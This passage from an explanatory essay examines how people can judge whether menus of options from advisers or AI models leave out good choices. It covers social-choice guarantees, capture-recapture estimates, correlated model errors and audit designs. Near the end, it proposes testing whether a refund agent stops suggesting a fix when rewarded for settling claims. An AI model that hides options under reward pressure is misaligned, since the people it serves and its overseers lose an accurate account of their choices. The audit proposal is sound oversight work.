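This is because the whole group was still in the pool when the method made the pick that removed the group's first members. The method could have picked a statement that 20 people rated at 5 or higher, so the 20 people it removed, including those members, must have rated its actual pick at least that high.

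The guarantee covers every statement anyone could write, so it applies to the feasible set and not just a menu. But it ensures a good match for only one member of each large group, and it does not cover groups smaller than 20.

It also assumes that the model performs both tasks perfectly and can take enough people into account at once. Fish and colleagues prove that no method could give the guarantee in this example if the model could write only for groups of up to 16. For large populations, the model can work from random samples if people's opinions have enough structure, such as differing along a few dimensions like religious to secular.

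In a pilot on abortion policy, the researchers used GPT-4o to turn the views of 100 Americans into five statements. They then asked 100 other people to rate the statements, and matched 20 of them to each one to make the average rating as high as possible. Of these 100 people, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

Much of that success may have come from the language model rather than the method. When the researchers simply gave GPT-4o all the answers and asked it for five statements, 78 people gave those ratings. The model's predictions were also off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale.

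Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a follow-up also called *Generative Social Choice*, worked out how much such errors weaken the guarantee. Suppose each prediction can be wrong by one point and the model's statements can fall one point short of the best possible. A group can then end up three points below the original guarantee, and no method can rule this out. Their system's slates scored higher than those of four simpler methods, but the scores came from GPT-4o, not from the people whose views the slates were meant to represent.

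Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, look for a single statement that a whole population can accept. Under their rule, 30 percent of voters can block a statement if they all prefer more than about 70 percent of the possible statements to it. But that 70 percent depends on how the statements are generated. A model that mostly writes variations on one view would make that view harder to block, so Chooi and colleagues say voters must find the source of the statements broadly acceptable.

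*Generation, Not Selection* (2026), a paper on computer access rules, makes the more general point that any guarantee about selecting from a set of candidates depends on whoever generated the set. The statements are also opinions, which only have to be popular, whereas a plan has to work. Boehmer and colleagues say that GPT-4o could not propose new city projects that were both popular and affordable.

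For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest a check that doesn't rely on the model. Participants would vote on one another's statements as well as on the slate, and the organisers would adopt the slate only if the votes on those statements revealed no large group it had ignored. This check can catch a missing view only if a participant wrote it down.

### Stating the criteria and the exclusions

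The adviser could have written on the sheet, "These are products my firm sells. I haven't considered your debts." The second sentence would probably have helped the client more than a general warning that other options exist, because it would have told her what else to consider. But people who write menus can only name the omissions they know about, so an adviser who never thought of debts would not have written that sentence.

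A menu-maker may also fail to apply its own criteria. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* tested three models from OpenAI and Anthropic on real New York rental listings. The models nearly always respected limits such as a maximum rent, and they recommended cheaper homes when told that rent mattered most. But those homes still cost an average of $606 a month more than the five cheapest suitable ones on the list they had seen. Telling the models unambiguously to put rent first made no practical difference. If such a model told a renter "I chose these for their low rent", it could still have left out cheaper suitable homes.

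Sometimes nobody has stated the criterion that decides which options appear. Pitenin (2026), in *Invisible to the Machine*, compared 2,208 answers from four AI assistants with a list of 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars in two areas of Bali. Places with more reviews or their own website were more likely to appear in an answer, but places with higher star ratings were not, once other factors were taken into account. An assistant that offers "the best cafés" may therefore be choosing from the best documented ones. The study can't show that having a website causes recommendations, and the company that funded it sells tools for becoming more visible to AI.

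### Asking a second source and estimating what is missing

A second adviser may name options that the first left out. Comparing their lists also gives an estimate of how many good options both missed.

Suppose one source lists 12 good options and another lists 10, with 6 in common. The second source found half of the first one's options. If it also found half of all the good options, there are 20 in total. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two lists' lengths divided by the number of options in common, here 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The two lists contain 16 different options (12 + 10 − 6), so about 4 are missing from both.

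Ecologists use this method, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. The estimate is rough with lists this short, as the table shows.

| Two lists, of 12 and 10 options | In common | Named in all | Estimated total | Estimated missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sources | 6 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
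| One fewer in common | 5 | 17 | 24 | 7 |
| One more in common | 7 | 15 | 17 | 2 |
| Two similar AI models | 9 | 13 | 13 | 0 |

The estimate assumes that being on one list doesn't make a good option more likely to be on the other. Lists from two similar AI models break this assumption. Suppose there are 20 good options, but both models learned from much the same text and neither ever suggests 7 of them. The other 13 appear on their lists as in the last row, and the large overlap makes the lists look complete.

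The same problem arose in 1998, when researchers used the overlap between search engines to estimate the size of the web. According to *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026), they recognised that their figure was a minimum because search engines tend to find the same pages. A later analysis that allowed for some pages being easier to find than others put the total about 2.5 times as high.

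Language models seem to share many mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas the usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when they were wrong, so better models may not be more independent.

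These studies concern wrong answers, not missing options. The evidence on open-ended questions is more disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that different models often give very similar answers to open-ended questions. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that nobody had measured how much people's answers to the same questions resemble each other.

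Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the answers. The models produced 37 different comparisons in total, but 26 of them appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors. Asking one model for a longer list may therefore reveal options that asking several models for their best idea would not.

Similar models can still be useful if the chooser combines their lists instead of keeping only what most of them agree on. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models the same legal questions. The majority's answer was right 84.3 percent of the time, less often than the best single model's (90.5 percent), but on 98.4 percent of questions at least one model was right. A combined list would nearly always have included the right answer, but also many wrong ones, so someone would still have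 to check which options work.

Asking one model the same question repeatedly can also give an estimate of how many options are missing. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses a method that Chao published in 1984, based on how many items appear only once or twice. In its standard form, you square the number of items seen once and divide by twice the number seen twice. The result is an approximate minimum for the number still unseen. If six options appeared once and three appeared twice, at least about six more remain (36/6). The estimate doesn't count options the model would never suggest.

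Mistakes in matching the lists can make an estimate too high. If one adviser writes "repay your mortgage" and another writes "reduce your debt", a careless reader will count one option as two and understate the overlap. Pitenin compared the Bali list with another directory and checked a sample of the places that seemed to be on only one list. A third of them were on both lists under different names.

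### Checking for an option that ought to be there

An auditor who already knows a good option can check whether the menu includes it. The rental study did this on a large scale. A model's recommendations included the cheapest suitable home 93.7 percent of the time when it had 10 suitable homes to choose from, but 53.5 percent of the time when it had 80. A test with a short list can therefore make a model look much more reliable than it will be in a large market.

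The cheapest home may not be the best, so the study also counted how often a model recommended a home when another on the list was cheaper, had a shorter commute and had at least as many bedrooms. It did so in 39 percent of recommendations. The auditor doesn't have to decide how much rent matters relative to commuting to make this comparison. A renter might still prefer the more expensive home for its light or its condition, which the data didn't cover. The percentage ranged from 17.6 to 51.1 depending on how the researchers put the list together, so figures from different audits may not be comparable.

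Auditors need to decide which omissions matter before they count them. In Bali, the assistants never recommended 85.6 percent of the places on Pitenin's list. That matters to the owners, but a visitor who wants a quiet café needs only a few good suggestions. Auditors also need to ask each question more than once, because the same assistant often gave a substantially different set of places when asked again. A café's absence from one answer is therefore weak evidence that the assistant usually leaves it out.

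An auditor could test a financial adviser by sending someone with $50,000 in cash and a mortgage at 7 percent. The tester would ask what to do with the money, then whether there are any other options, and finally whether repaying the mortgage is possible. The answers would help distinguish an adviser who forgot about repayment from one who kept quiet about it or tried to hide it. Sending similar testers to advisers who earn no commission would help show whether pay influences what advisers leave out.

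Overseers could test the refund agent in the same way, by simulating a fault that restoring the earlier version would clearly fix. They could run the test with and without a reward for settling more claims, and compare how often the agent suggests restoring the earlier version.

These tests find only omissions that the auditor has thought of. A firm that learns which options auditors look for can also add only those, so auditors need to vary the case, perhaps by giving the next tester an unpaid credit card instead of a mortgage.
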